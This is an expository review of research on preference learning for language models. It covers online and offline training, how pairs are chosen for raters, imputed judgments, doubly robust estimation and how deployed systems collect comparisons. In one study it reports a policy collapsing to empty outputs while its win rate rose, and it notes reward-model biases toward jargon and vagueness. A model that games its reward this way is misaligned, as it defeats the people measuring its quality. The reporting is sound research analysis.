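In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using the same set of judged pairs. Offline training fits the policy directly to the pairs. Online training first fits a preference model to them, then has the policy generate new pairs, which the preference model judges. Both methods used the same loss function. An 11-billion-parameter model took the place of human raters, and the policies and preference models had 770 million parameters each.

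On all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Arena conversations, both methods improved the policy at first and later made it worse. Online training usually did better at the same KL distance, and its best result was higher on every dataset.

However, the online method received no extra judgments from the simulated raters. The preference model imputed the additional labels. The result shows that a policy learns more from its own current outputs than from a fixed dataset, even when a model supplies the judgments. It doesn't show how much raters' judgments of those outputs would add. They would probably add something, because the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original pairs. Tang and colleagues think this loss of accuracy partly explains why online training also over-optimised.

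The researchers then tested whether the online method did better simply because it covered more outputs. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy saw the same outputs and judgments in a different order, but on most datasets it did little better than one trained on the original offline pairs. On the Arena data, however, the shuffled pairs closed most of the gap. They also worked about as well as online training when the policy only learned to imitate the winner of each pair, and on two of three tasks the gap was smaller with larger policies. Coverage therefore explains more of the difference for some learners than for others.

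Another of their tests resembles a shop's large order. They took a policy that had finished online training, had it generate both outputs for every prompt, and had the 11-billion-parameter model judge them. These outputs were much better than those in the original pairs, but a policy trained offline on them improved only slightly. Pairs in which at least one output came from the starting policy worked better, probably because this loss, like DPO's, depends on the relative probabilities of the two outputs in a pair. If the starting policy almost never writes either output, it can learn which is better without becoming much more likely to write the better one. A shop that learns it should stock 40 papers can order 40 the next morning, but a policy can't always use what it learns from judgments of outputs it rarely writes.

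The gap between online and offline methods may vary by setting. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows theoretically that training with a reward model, ordinary DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on which rewards and policies the models cannot represent.

Reward models also fail on unfamiliar behaviour in tasks that don't involve language. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied continuous control tasks, in which a program learns to control movement and a rater compares stretches of its behaviour, called trajectories. The reward models were reliable only on trajectories similar to those already judged, which make up the preference buffer. Errors on trajectories like those the current policy produces did direct harm, because the next policy update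 relied on those scores.

Their remedy, proximal policy exploration, explores more in poorly covered regions close to the current policy and collects judgments on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. In their experiments, this made better use of feedback than earlier methods did. Expanding coverage in small steps rather than one large jump seems sensible given Tang and colleagues' result, although how far a policy can usefully jump may differ between control tasks and language.

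### Google DeepMind's comparison of four methods

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how many judgments developers can save by changing which outputs raters see. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. For each prompt, a simulated rater made one choice between two outputs. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger system than the Gemma model.

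| Method | Source of the shown outputs | How the pair is chosen | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | At random | After all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Most recent policy | At random | After every 25,600 choices, with training restarted each time |
| Online | Current policy | Two at random from 16 sampled outputs | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The pair with the most disputed outcome among 16 sampled outputs | After every 64 choices |

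The last method selects pairs using an ensemble of 100 small networks added to the reward model. The networks start from different random weights and learn from the same rater choices. Their predictions converge where those choices provide enough evidence and continue to differ elsewhere. For each of the 120 possible pairs of 16 outputs, every network predicts the chance that one output beats the other. The rater sees the pair for which these predictions have the largest variance.

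The method selects pairs for which the networks' predictions differ, which are not necessarily the pairs with an average prediction near 50 percent. Suppose half the networks give A a 90 percent chance of beating B and the other half give it 10 percent, while all of them give C a 50 percent chance of beating D. The average prediction is 50 percent for both pairs, but the method picks A and B because the rater's choice will show that many of the networks were probably wrong. Another judgment of C and D would add little information, since all the networks already rate them about equally good.

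One example prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater's choice would show which answer was right.

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the chance that the simulated rater prefers the trained policy's output to the starting policy's, averaged over 1,000 prompts not used in training.

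### On-policy data and the choice of pairs

The tenfold saving comes from several changes at once, so the effect of on-policy data is easiest to see in the periodic method, which differs from offline training only in collecting its later pairs from newer policies. The periodic method did clearly better than offline training with the same number of choices.

The online method also did better than offline training, but it changes more than the source of the outputs. It updates the reward model and the policy continually. It also trains the policy on the outputs that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16, whether or not the rater saw them, and adds a small positive constant to each training signal. Without this constant, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed, so an online method with the same data but no constant could have performed much worse. Asghari and colleagues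 also tried updating the policy without a reward model, as DPO does, but the results were not competitive.

The effect of choosing pairs is easier to isolate. The online and information-directed methods both sample 16 outputs from the current policy and update the policy in the same way. They differ in which two outputs the rater sees and in the shape of the reward model's last layers. Changing those layers did not improve the other methods, so the choice of pairs probably explains why the information-directed method did better. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and the choice of pairs each greatly reduce the data needed, but their tenfold figure is for all the changes combined.

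An earlier study by the team, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), tested the choice of pairs on its own. Only the reward model learned, while the small language model that generated the outputs, Gemini Nano, stayed the same. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidates, and an algorithm picked two to show a simulated rater. To measure progress, the researchers generated 100 new outputs for each test prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and compared it with an ordinary output from Gemini Nano.

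They tried four ways of picking the pair:

- **Passive exploration** takes two random outputs.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favours outputs with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- **Infomax** takes the pair whose outcome an ensemble of ten networks disputes most.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks a network at random and takes its favourite output, then repeats this until it has a second, different output.

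Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 choices, it matched the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. All the outputs came from the same fixed model, so on-policy data can't explain the difference.

Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept asking raters about outputs already known to be poor. The networks' predictions may differ on which of two bad outputs is worse, but developers don't need to know that. Double Thompson sampling shows raters only outputs that at least one network scores highest among the candidates. The 2026 study used a rule like infomax and still greatly reduced the amount of feedback needed, possibly because its policy kept improving and so generated fewer poor candidates. The study did not include double Thompson sampling, so its results don't establish which rule is better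 in that setting.

Accounting for uncertainty also helped correct mistakes. For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5 percent of the time. After 40,000 choices, the reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration still scored the second answer higher. The model trained with double Thompson sampling had also scored the second answer higher at times, but its networks' predictions still differed, and it ended up scoring the first higher.

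### A test in which random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing pairs over using random ones. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, with pairs selected either at random or by a method called active preference learning. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 acted as raters. The table gives win rates against the starting policy on the harmlessness task for two of these raters, averaged over three runs.

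| Policy | Rater | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork reward model | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Skywork reward model | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork reward model | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds compared with 9. Developers might accept the extra computing if it saved enough expensive human judgments, but in this test it saved none.

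The selection rule was very different from Google DeepMind's. It first picked the prompts with the most uncertainty in the policy's output. It then picked the pairs whose policy-implied scores differed most, which are the pairs with the clearest winner according to the policy. An ensemble that agreed on the winner would give such a pair low priority, and Chen and colleagues' theory suggests that lopsided comparisons carry little information. The result is good evidence against this rule, but weaker evidence against choosing pairs by disagreement. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule and that larger models might behave differently.

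They also suggest that random pairs may be informative enough because a modern language model already writes varied and reasonable outputs. That explanation would apply to any rule for choosing pairs. Google DeepMind's results count against it as a general claim, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was at least as capable a starting point as most of these policies.

Selecting pairs did have one benefit. When Gemma 2B trained on random pairs judged by a safety reward model called Beaver, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but it did not fall with selected pairs. The size of the fall varied enormously between the random-pair runs, which suggests that some of them collapsed. In one collapse that Oh and colleagues describe, average output length went from 206 characters to zero within 500 steps, while the win rate rose above 70 percent. Poor coverage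 did not cause this collapse, because the rater judged the policy's current outputs throughout. Judging current outputs can't prevent over-optimisation if the rater prefers an empty answer.

### Limits of the tenfold saving

The simulated rater in the Google DeepMind study exactly follows the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Human raters may not follow it, for instance if their preferences form cycles. They may also find disputed pairs harder to judge, which would make their answers less reliable on the pairs the method selects. The simulated rater also measured the final win rates, so if training exploited one of its quirks, that would count as an improvement.

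Asghari and colleagues project that with a million choices, the information-directed method would match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold saving. They fitted the same formula to both methods,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate after n choices, and a and b are constants for each method. A saving that grows from tenfold at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold. The projection extends offline training to 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment had prompts. The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100 percent. In the 2024 study, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited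 capacity of the reward model.

All 16 candidates come from the current policy, which is the most important limit for the problem of unshown outputs. If the policy writes an excellent answer once in a million times, sampling 16 outputs instead of two for each of 10,000 prompts raises the chance that the answer appears at least once from 2 to 15 percent, and the ensemble still has to select it. The policy also chooses each token from only the five it finds most probable, so it can't produce an answer that needs a token outside those five at any point, unless training first makes that token more probable.

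This is like a shopkeeper choosing which goods from the stock room to put on the shelf. A good choice can reveal a lot about customers' tastes, and the stock changes as the shopkeeper learns. But the shopkeeper never orders a product just to find out whether customers would like it.

### Changing one feature at a time

Developers can write an informative pair themselves instead of waiting for a policy to produce one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers built to differ in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness.

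The researchers first had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, for instance by filling a plain explanation with jargon. They then had it rewrite the result to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Rewriting can also change other things, such as grammar or tone. If the researchers had compared the jargon-filled version with the original, those changes might have affected the reward model's score. After the second rewrite, both versions have similar side effects.

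For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which answer was better. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of cases on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Disagreement was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, but only around 15 percent for lists, because people also preferred them.

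Some of this disagreement comes from noise among the raters. If each rater has a 70 percent chance of agreeing with the prevailing view, a majority of three agrees with it 78 percent of the time, so even a reward model that always matched the prevailing view would disagree with the majority in 22 percent of cases. But rater noise can't easily explain the large differences between features, or why the reward models favoured jargon and vagueness so much more often than people did.

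The problem may have arisen from the original training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 percent of the time, possibly because it was also more informed or more complete. People favoured jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where the rest of the content was meant to stay the same. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

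Adding jargon to a response on purpose separates the effect of the jargon from the effect of a well-informed writer. Similarly, removing Snickers from a vending machine on planned days separates customers' switching to other snacks from the effect of a busy week. The jargon experiment allows a more direct comparison because the same person can compare both versions of a response, while the machine's owner has to compare days with and without Snickers.

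A writer can hardly change one feature of a text without changing others. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' illustrations, the long version of a sentence about exercise also adds technical language and advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day. A rater who prefers the short version may dislike the jargon more than the length. The researchers also have to think of a feature before they can test it, so their pairs would not reveal a preference for a feature outside the five they tested.

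They also tried to correct the reward models with rewritten answers. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the label that the chosen answer was better. Further training on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table shows the effect on each feature.

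| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 percentage points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The results were mixed because a rule, not raters, labelled the new pairs, and it treated every added feature as a fault. This helped where the reward models overvalued the feature. But the models already preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so the rule pushed both preferences too far below people's. The training pairs were also less closely matched than the test pairs. The chosen answer was already better before the rejected one was rewritten, and only the rejected one went through GPT-4o. A reward model could therefore learn to penalise GPT-4o's rewriting as well as the intended feature.

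Labelling the new pairs by rule is a form of imputation. Asking people to judge them would have made the correction a form of exploration and avoided the rule's errors.

### Which parts of exploration have support

The evidence is strongest for drawing new outputs from the current policy. Google DeepMind's periodic method improved when little else changed, and Tang and colleagues found an advantage even without new judgments from the rater. Only two studies, both by one team and with simulated raters, support choosing pairs by disagreement, but the savings were large and the 2024 study rules out on-policy data as the cause. Oh and colleagues showed that a poorly suited rule can require more resources without any benefit.

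There is much less evidence for the equivalent of a large order, showing raters outputs that the policy hardly ever writes. Tang and colleagues' pairs from a much better policy barely helped offline training, though they might have been more useful for training a separate reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs exposed errors that ordinary comparisons had hidden. Theirs is also the only one of these language-model experiments that collected new judgments from people, but they did not use those judgments for training.

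A direct test would add rewritten answers, or answers from other models, to the 16 candidates and let the ensemble select pairs from the full set. Human raters would compare the answers in each pair and separately judge whether each one was acceptable. If the policy needed fewer judgments to improve than when it supplies every candidate itself, preference learning would have a working counterpart to the large order.

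## Experiments that fill in missing judgments

Human judgments are expensive, so developers often use a model's judgments instead. In preference learning, imputation means generating an output that no person has judged and having a model judge it in place of a rater. Ordinary preference learning uses these judgments to train the policy. Some methods also add them to the reward model's training data or combine them with human judgments that can correct their errors.

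### Where the filled-in judgment comes from

The cheapest way to fill in missing judgments is to have the reward model predict them. Developers sample new pairs of outputs, let the model predict the preferred output in each pair, and retrain it on these predictions along with the raters' choices. *GRAM-R²* (2025) repeats this over several batches. The main danger it identifies is that wrong labels from one round can make the next round worse.

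Labels taken from a reward model's own predictions add no information about raters. Suppose the model gives output A a 70 percent chance of beating B. If developers use that figure as the label, the training penalty for the pair is lowest when the model predicts 70 percent, which it already does, so retraining leaves its scores unchanged. If they round the label to a win for A, retraining pushes the prediction above 70 percent, although no rater has expressed a new preference. Rounding can help when the model's confident predictions are usually right, but otherwise it reinforces the model's mistakes.

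*PerSPL* (2026) fills in the missing preferences of individual users. To limit how far an early mistake can spread, it keeps only confident predictions, calibrates each user's scores on choices the user actually made, and restarts the reward model from random weights before each round.

Agreement among samples can also supply missing judgments. If a policy answers the same question ten times and seven answers match, developers can treat the common answer as the better one. This assumes that correct answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training on majority answers can collapse, because the policy earns a reward for agreeing with itself even when it is wrong. Using majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model gave similar performance and kept training stable. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines each new label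 with the average of the labels from earlier rounds.

A separate AI judge can add outside information because its developers trained it on other data. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared AI verdicts with human labels on 1,000 test pairs. When Llama 3.1 405B chose between two outputs, it agreed with people on 73 percent of summaries, 68 percent of helpfulness pairs and 60 percent of harmlessness pairs. When it scored each output separately and the higher score won, agreement rose to 79, 74 and 82 percent. The filled-in judgments depend on how developers question the judge as well as which judge they use.

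### Reward Learning on Policy

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, tried to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changed, without collecting new human labels. They trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way, starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 10,000 judged pairs. They then sampled ten outputs per instruction from the trained policy, used these to retrain the reward model, and trained a new policy against it.

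They retrained the reward model in two ways. One, unsupervised multi-view learning, treats two outputs for the same instruction as two views of the same thing. An extra training term encourages the reward model to represent what the outputs have in common and discard the rest. This method supplies no judgments, but it exposes the reward model to the kind of text that the policy now writes. However, it may lead the reward model to discard some of the differences on which raters base their choices.

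Synthetic preference generation supplies judgments by grouping the ten outputs by meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of them, the winner is the output in that group with the highest reward score, and the loser is a random output from the other groups. If no group is large enough, the method skips the instruction.

The table shows how often each policy's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. AlpacaFarm, LLMBar and Vicuna are sets of test instructions.

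| Method | AlpacaFarm, AI judge | AlpacaFarm, human judges | LLMBar, AI judge | Vicuna, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 55.1% | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| Multi-view learning | 49.1% | 56.5% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Synthetic preferences | 50.2% | 57.4% | 50.5% | 62.5% |

Both methods did better than ordinary training on every test, but the gains are small. AlpacaFarm has 805 instructions, so chance could move each win rate by more than three points, and the largest gain with human judges was 2.3 points. Vicuna has 80 instructions, so a gain of five points amounts to four answers.

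Lang and colleagues also compared ways of labelling the policy's outputs, using AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator as the standard of accuracy.

| Source of the labels | Label accuracy | Win rate on AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, judging two of its own outputs | 52% | 46.0% |
| The first reward model | 56% | 48.9% |
| Agreement among ten outputs, all instructions | 55% | 48.7% |
| Agreement among ten outputs, confident cases only | 59% | 50.2% |

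The policy's own labels were barely more accurate than guesses, and training on them gave a slightly lower win rate than ordinary training. The other labels were not much more accurate, yet they seem to have helped. Part of the gain may come from length, since the winners in synthetic preference generation averaged 510 characters and the losers 449.

The method also skips many of the prompts for which human judgments matter most. It kept requests to explain why the sky is blue and to find synonyms for "tenacious", but rejected a request for a fruit to add to a fruit salad because the answers varied too much. Agreement among answers is a useful signal when a question has one right answer, but people can like several different answers to an open-ended request.

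### Model-made labels compared with human ones

Researchers can find out what human labels add by training reward models on the same pairs of outputs and changing only the source of the labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with a method that uses no human labels. It starts with a few randomly labeled pairs, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It searches for a set of labels in which a pretrained language model can predict each label from all the others, and it rules out contradictions such as A beating B and B beating A.

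The first experiment applied the method to about 2,000 pairs of answers from the Alpaca dataset, where one person per pair had labeled which answer was more helpful and harmless. Models trained on the method's labels agreed with the majority of four human raters 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for models trained on the dataset's human labels and 65.2 percent for models trained on GPT-4o's labels.

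A harder test used 5,000 pairs and the human labels that Anthropic collects for its commercial models. A reward model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better with self-made labels than with human ones, but one based on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet did better with human labels. On two difficult test sets, covering chat and mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels scored 66 percent. Self-made labels had a clear advantage only when there were far more of them. Training on 5,000 self-made labels gave better results than training on 512 human labels, by 15.2 percent with Haiku and 6 percent with Sonnet.

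Wen and colleagues then trained two assistants, one against each kind of reward model. They scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. This test is especially relevant to unshown outputs because it covers what the trained policies wrote. However, the scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't show that people would like the two assistants equally.

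The method fails when the model has no reason to connect a preference with quality. In one experiment, the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. The model's own labels were no better than chance, whereas a few dozen human choices might have revealed the pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found a related weakness. When the researchers added signs of sycophancy to mathematics problems, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy mostly fell by less than 5 points when they added a punctuation feature, and by less than 2 when they changed the grammatical tense. They attribute this to the methods finding whichever distinction is most prominent to the model, which may not be the one developers care about.

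Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found a much larger advantage for human judgments. They took preference pairs from public datasets, checked the existing labels in different ways, and added the pairs to a reward model's training data. Checking by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points more than their unaided checks did.

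The quality of the human work made a large difference. In a separate comparison, judgments from people who saw only the conversation and the two outputs raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when people also had written guidance for each pair, and 74.2 when they had both the guidance and tools such as search engines. The three conditions used different sets of pairs, which had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart before the human work, so the first gain may be due to chance. Differences in the quality of human work probably explain much of the disagreement with the Alpaca result, because a capable model can match one quick human judgment per pair but has more difficulty matching someone who looks up the facts and runs the code.

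Apart from the comparison of assistants, these tests cover outputs that were already in a dataset. Good results on these known cases don't establish accuracy on the missing ones. Testing imputed demand by hiding sales from in-stock hours has the same limitation.

### Predictions with a correction from real judgments

Doubly robust estimation, which comes from research on missing data and causal inference, uses both predictions and real judgments. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, apply it to texts with numerical ratings. They estimate a new policy's average rating as

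average of g(y) over the new policy's outputs
+ average of (π(y) / q(y)) · (Y − g(y)) over the judged outputs.

Here g(y) is the predicted rating of output y, and Y is its actual rating. The new policy writes y with probability π(y), and q(y) is the display probability, the chance that a rater was shown y. The first line is pure imputation. The second line measures how wrong the predictions were on judged outputs, with more weight on outputs the new policy writes more often than raters saw them.

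Suppose 80 percent of the answers raters saw were plain and 20 percent were detailed, and a new policy reverses these shares. Raters approve of 60 percent of plain answers and 90 percent of detailed ones, so the new policy's true approval rate is 84 percent. A prediction model is accurate for plain answers but predicts only 50 percent approval for detailed ones, so its estimate for the new policy is 52 percent. In the judged data, approval of detailed answers is 40 points higher than predicted. Detailed answers are weighted by their new share divided by their old one, 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. They make up 0.2 of the judged data, so the correction is 0.2 × 4 × 40 = 32 points, which raises the estimate to 84 percent.

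The estimate stays correct if either ingredient is right:

- If the predictions are right, actual ratings differ from them only by chance. The differences average zero whatever weights the developers use, so wrong display probabilities do no harm.
- If the display probabilities are right, an output that raters see with probability q(y) gets a weight of π(y) / q(y). Multiplying the two leaves π(y), so the correction equals the average prediction error on the new policy's outputs and cancels it.

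If both are wrong, some error remains. Developers who believed that raters saw detailed answers 40 percent of the time would give those answers a weight of 2, which would correct the estimate only to 68 percent.

An output with a display probability of zero never appears in the second line, so nothing corrects the model's prediction for it. If raters saw none of the kind of output that makes up half of the new policy's outputs, and the model predicts 90 percent approval for that kind when the true rate is 30 percent, the overall estimate is 30 percentage points too high. Collecting more judgments of other outputs won't fix this error. A tiny display probability is little better in practice, because the weight becomes so large that one judgment can determine the estimate.

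Lin and colleagues therefore assume that the new policy writes only texts that raters could have seen. They expect this to hold in practice, partly because developers often fine-tune a model on similar texts first. But if raters see texts from a fixed collection, every other text has a display probability of zero. In their experiments, the researchers estimated display probabilities with a language model fine-tuned on that collection. This model can assign some probability to a text outside the collection, so the formula can be computed, but raters still haven't judged that text.

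They tested the correction by training the prediction model on reversed ratings of texts about the Hong Kong protests. A policy trained on predictions alone became significantly worse in GPT-4's comparisons, but the doubly robust version did not. With unreversed ratings, however, a version that used only weighted judgments beat the doubly robust one on this dataset, probably because the ratings were so hard to predict that the predictions mainly added noise.

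Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend the method to pairs. They estimate how often a new policy's outputs would beat the reference policy's. If a rater compares y₁ with y₂, the correction from that judgment is

½ · (w(y₁) − w(y₂)) · (Z − g(y₁, y₂)),

where Z is 1 if the rater chose y₁ and 0 otherwise, g is the predicted chance of that choice, and w(y) is the new policy's probability of writing y divided by the reference policy's. If y₁ wins more often than predicted and the new policy favours y₁ over y₂, the estimate goes up. If training has changed the probabilities of both outputs by the same factor, the judgment makes no correction.

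They prove that the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the preference model and the reference policy, so when both errors are fairly small, the bias is much smaller. In a test on film reviews, where they knew that the new policy should win 68.1 percent of comparisons, they replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. The estimate still became accurate as comparisons accumulated when only one was wrong, but it hardly improved after about 800 comparisons when both were.

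On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4o, policies trained with this method won 57.5 to 98.5 percent of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a version using the Bradley–Terry model performed about as well as DPO. The proofs again require a limit on w(y). In practice, Xu and colleagues cap very large weights to keep training stable, which weakens the correction for outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

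### Filling in pairs from the reference policy

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use imputation when the preference model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of scores can reproduce how raters choose. Preferences that form cycles, for example, don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization or VRPO, trains two models on the raters' choices. The auxiliary model is flexible and can allow cycles, while the main one is simpler. VRPO then samples new pairs of outputs from the reference policy, lets the auxiliary model predict the raters' choices, and trains the main model to minimise

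penalty on the real choices
− predicted penalty on the same pairs
+ predicted penalty on the new pairs.

If the developers know the reference policy, the last two terms are equal on average, so they introduce no bias. They are included to remove the random error that comes from which pairs raters happened to see.

In the earlier example, raters like answers of about 300 words best, and the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. Half the pairs from the reference policy contain a 100-word and a 200-word answer, and the other half contain a 400-word and a 500-word answer, so with unlimited data the line would be flat. By chance, raters judge 60 of the shorter pairs and 40 of the longer ones. The longer answer in each pair then wins about 55 percent of the time, and ordinary training produces a reward that rises by 0.19 points for every 100 words. An accurate auxiliary model predicts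 that the longer answer wins in 73 percent of the shorter pairs and 27 percent of the longer ones. Since the new pairs contain both kinds equally often, the correction lowers the longer answer's estimated win rate from 55 percent to 50, and the line becomes flat.

That is the best straight line for these outputs, but it still can't represent a preference for 300 words. Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO makes the fitted model less variable when the model is misspecified, but has no lasting advantage when the model is correct. Its target is the fit that ordinary training would reach with unlimited comparisons from the reference policy. The new pairs have no human judgments, but they come from the same source as the pairs shown to raters, so they don't extend coverage to outputs the reference policy rarely produces.

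With GPT as the judge, VRPO's answers beat standard DPO's about 77 to 81 percent of the time on the Helpful and Harmless data. Against Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, VRPO won 53 to 64 percent of the time, depending on how randomly the policies sampled their answers. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a broader set of instructions, VRPO beat the starting model 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.9 percent for Dr. DPO and 84.1 percent for DPO. No people judged these comparisons, and they don't separate the benefit of the new pairs from that of the flexible auxiliary model, which standard DPO lacks.

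The assumption of a known reference policy also held only approximately. For the dialogues, the researchers used a model they had fine-tuned on the dataset as the reference policy. For a summarisation task, they used a public model that matched the source of the outputs less closely, and VRPO still beat DPO, but by a smaller margin.

### How a filled-in judgment differs from a filled-in sale

EM also replaces missing values with predictions, but it isn't a close precedent for filling in missing judgments, because its predictions can use a known bound on the missing value, which an unjudged output lacks. Suppose a shop's demand averages 10 units a day with a standard deviation of 4. If the shop stocks 12 units and sells out, EM fills in 14.6. If the shop instead loses that day's record, the best prediction is 10, and adding it leaves the average unchanged. The sold-out day changes the estimate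 only because the shopkeeper knows that demand was at least 12.

The same difference appears in the probability of the records. A sold-out day contributes the chance that demand exceeds the stock, which is higher under some demand distributions than others, so it helps to choose among them. For an unjudged pair, either A or B would have won, and

P(A beats B) + P(B beats A) = 1

whatever their rewards are. A factor of 1 favours no set of scores over another. If developers chose the shown pairs without regard to how raters would judge them, applying EM to the unjudged pairs would return the scores that the judged pairs already gave.

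EM also benefits from demand being a single number whose distribution may plausibly follow a bell curve. The shop can check part of that curve against days with leftover stock. Raters' reactions to a text depend on its accuracy, tone, length and much else, and no standard curve describes them all, so the prediction for an unjudged output depends entirely on the imputing model.

The two problems are most alike when the shop must estimate demand far above the most it has ever stocked, because that estimate also comes mainly from the assumed model.

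### When the imputing model may be enough

Imputation is safest for outputs that differ only slightly from shown ones. The straight line and the curve that peaks at 300 words both fitted raters' choices between 100 and 200 words, but they gave opposite predictions for a 600-word answer. For an unshown answer of 210 words, the line gives a 52.5 percent chance of beating the 200-word answer and the curve gives 51.6 percent, so it hardly matters which is right. But even a one-word change, such as deleting "not" from medical advice, may reverse a rater's judgment.

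Models can also supply judgments when a task has a checkable answer. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) trained a reward model to recognise whether answers followed explicit constraints, using about 14,000 automatically labelled examples. Replacing the automatic labels with manual ones brought no significant improvement. In *Better, Faster* (2026), models trained on majority answers to reasoning problems did slightly worse than those trained on the true answers, but still gained 6.14 percent on average. The constraints and the problems largely determine what counts as correct, so a rater has less to decide.

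An AI judge trained on other data may be enough if the people who supplied those data would judge the new outputs much as the intended users would. Developers can test this assumption by having people judge a small random sample of the new policy's outputs. Suppose the AI judge approves 80 percent of all outputs. In a sample of 200, it approves 30 that people reject and rejects 10 that people approve, so its approval rate is 10 points too high. The corrected estimate is 70 percent, give or take about 6 points. This correction is the doubly robust formula with every weight equal to 1, and it works because each of the new policy's outputs had a known chance of being shown to a rater.

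## Records from deployed systems

Developers of deployed chatbots have mostly dealt with unfamiliar outputs by paying people to judge new ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as normal in production, where teams keep updating their preference data and reward models. Developers also record what users do with the answers, which costs much less but is harder to interpret.

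### Fresh comparisons at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons in three stages. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In the first stage, the replies came from a model with no preference training. In the second, the model usually wrote 16 candidates for a reply, and crowdworkers saw the one that a reward model scored highest. In the third, the replies came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated about once a week for five weeks.

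| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no preference training | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several candidates | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies updated weekly | 22,000 | 67% |

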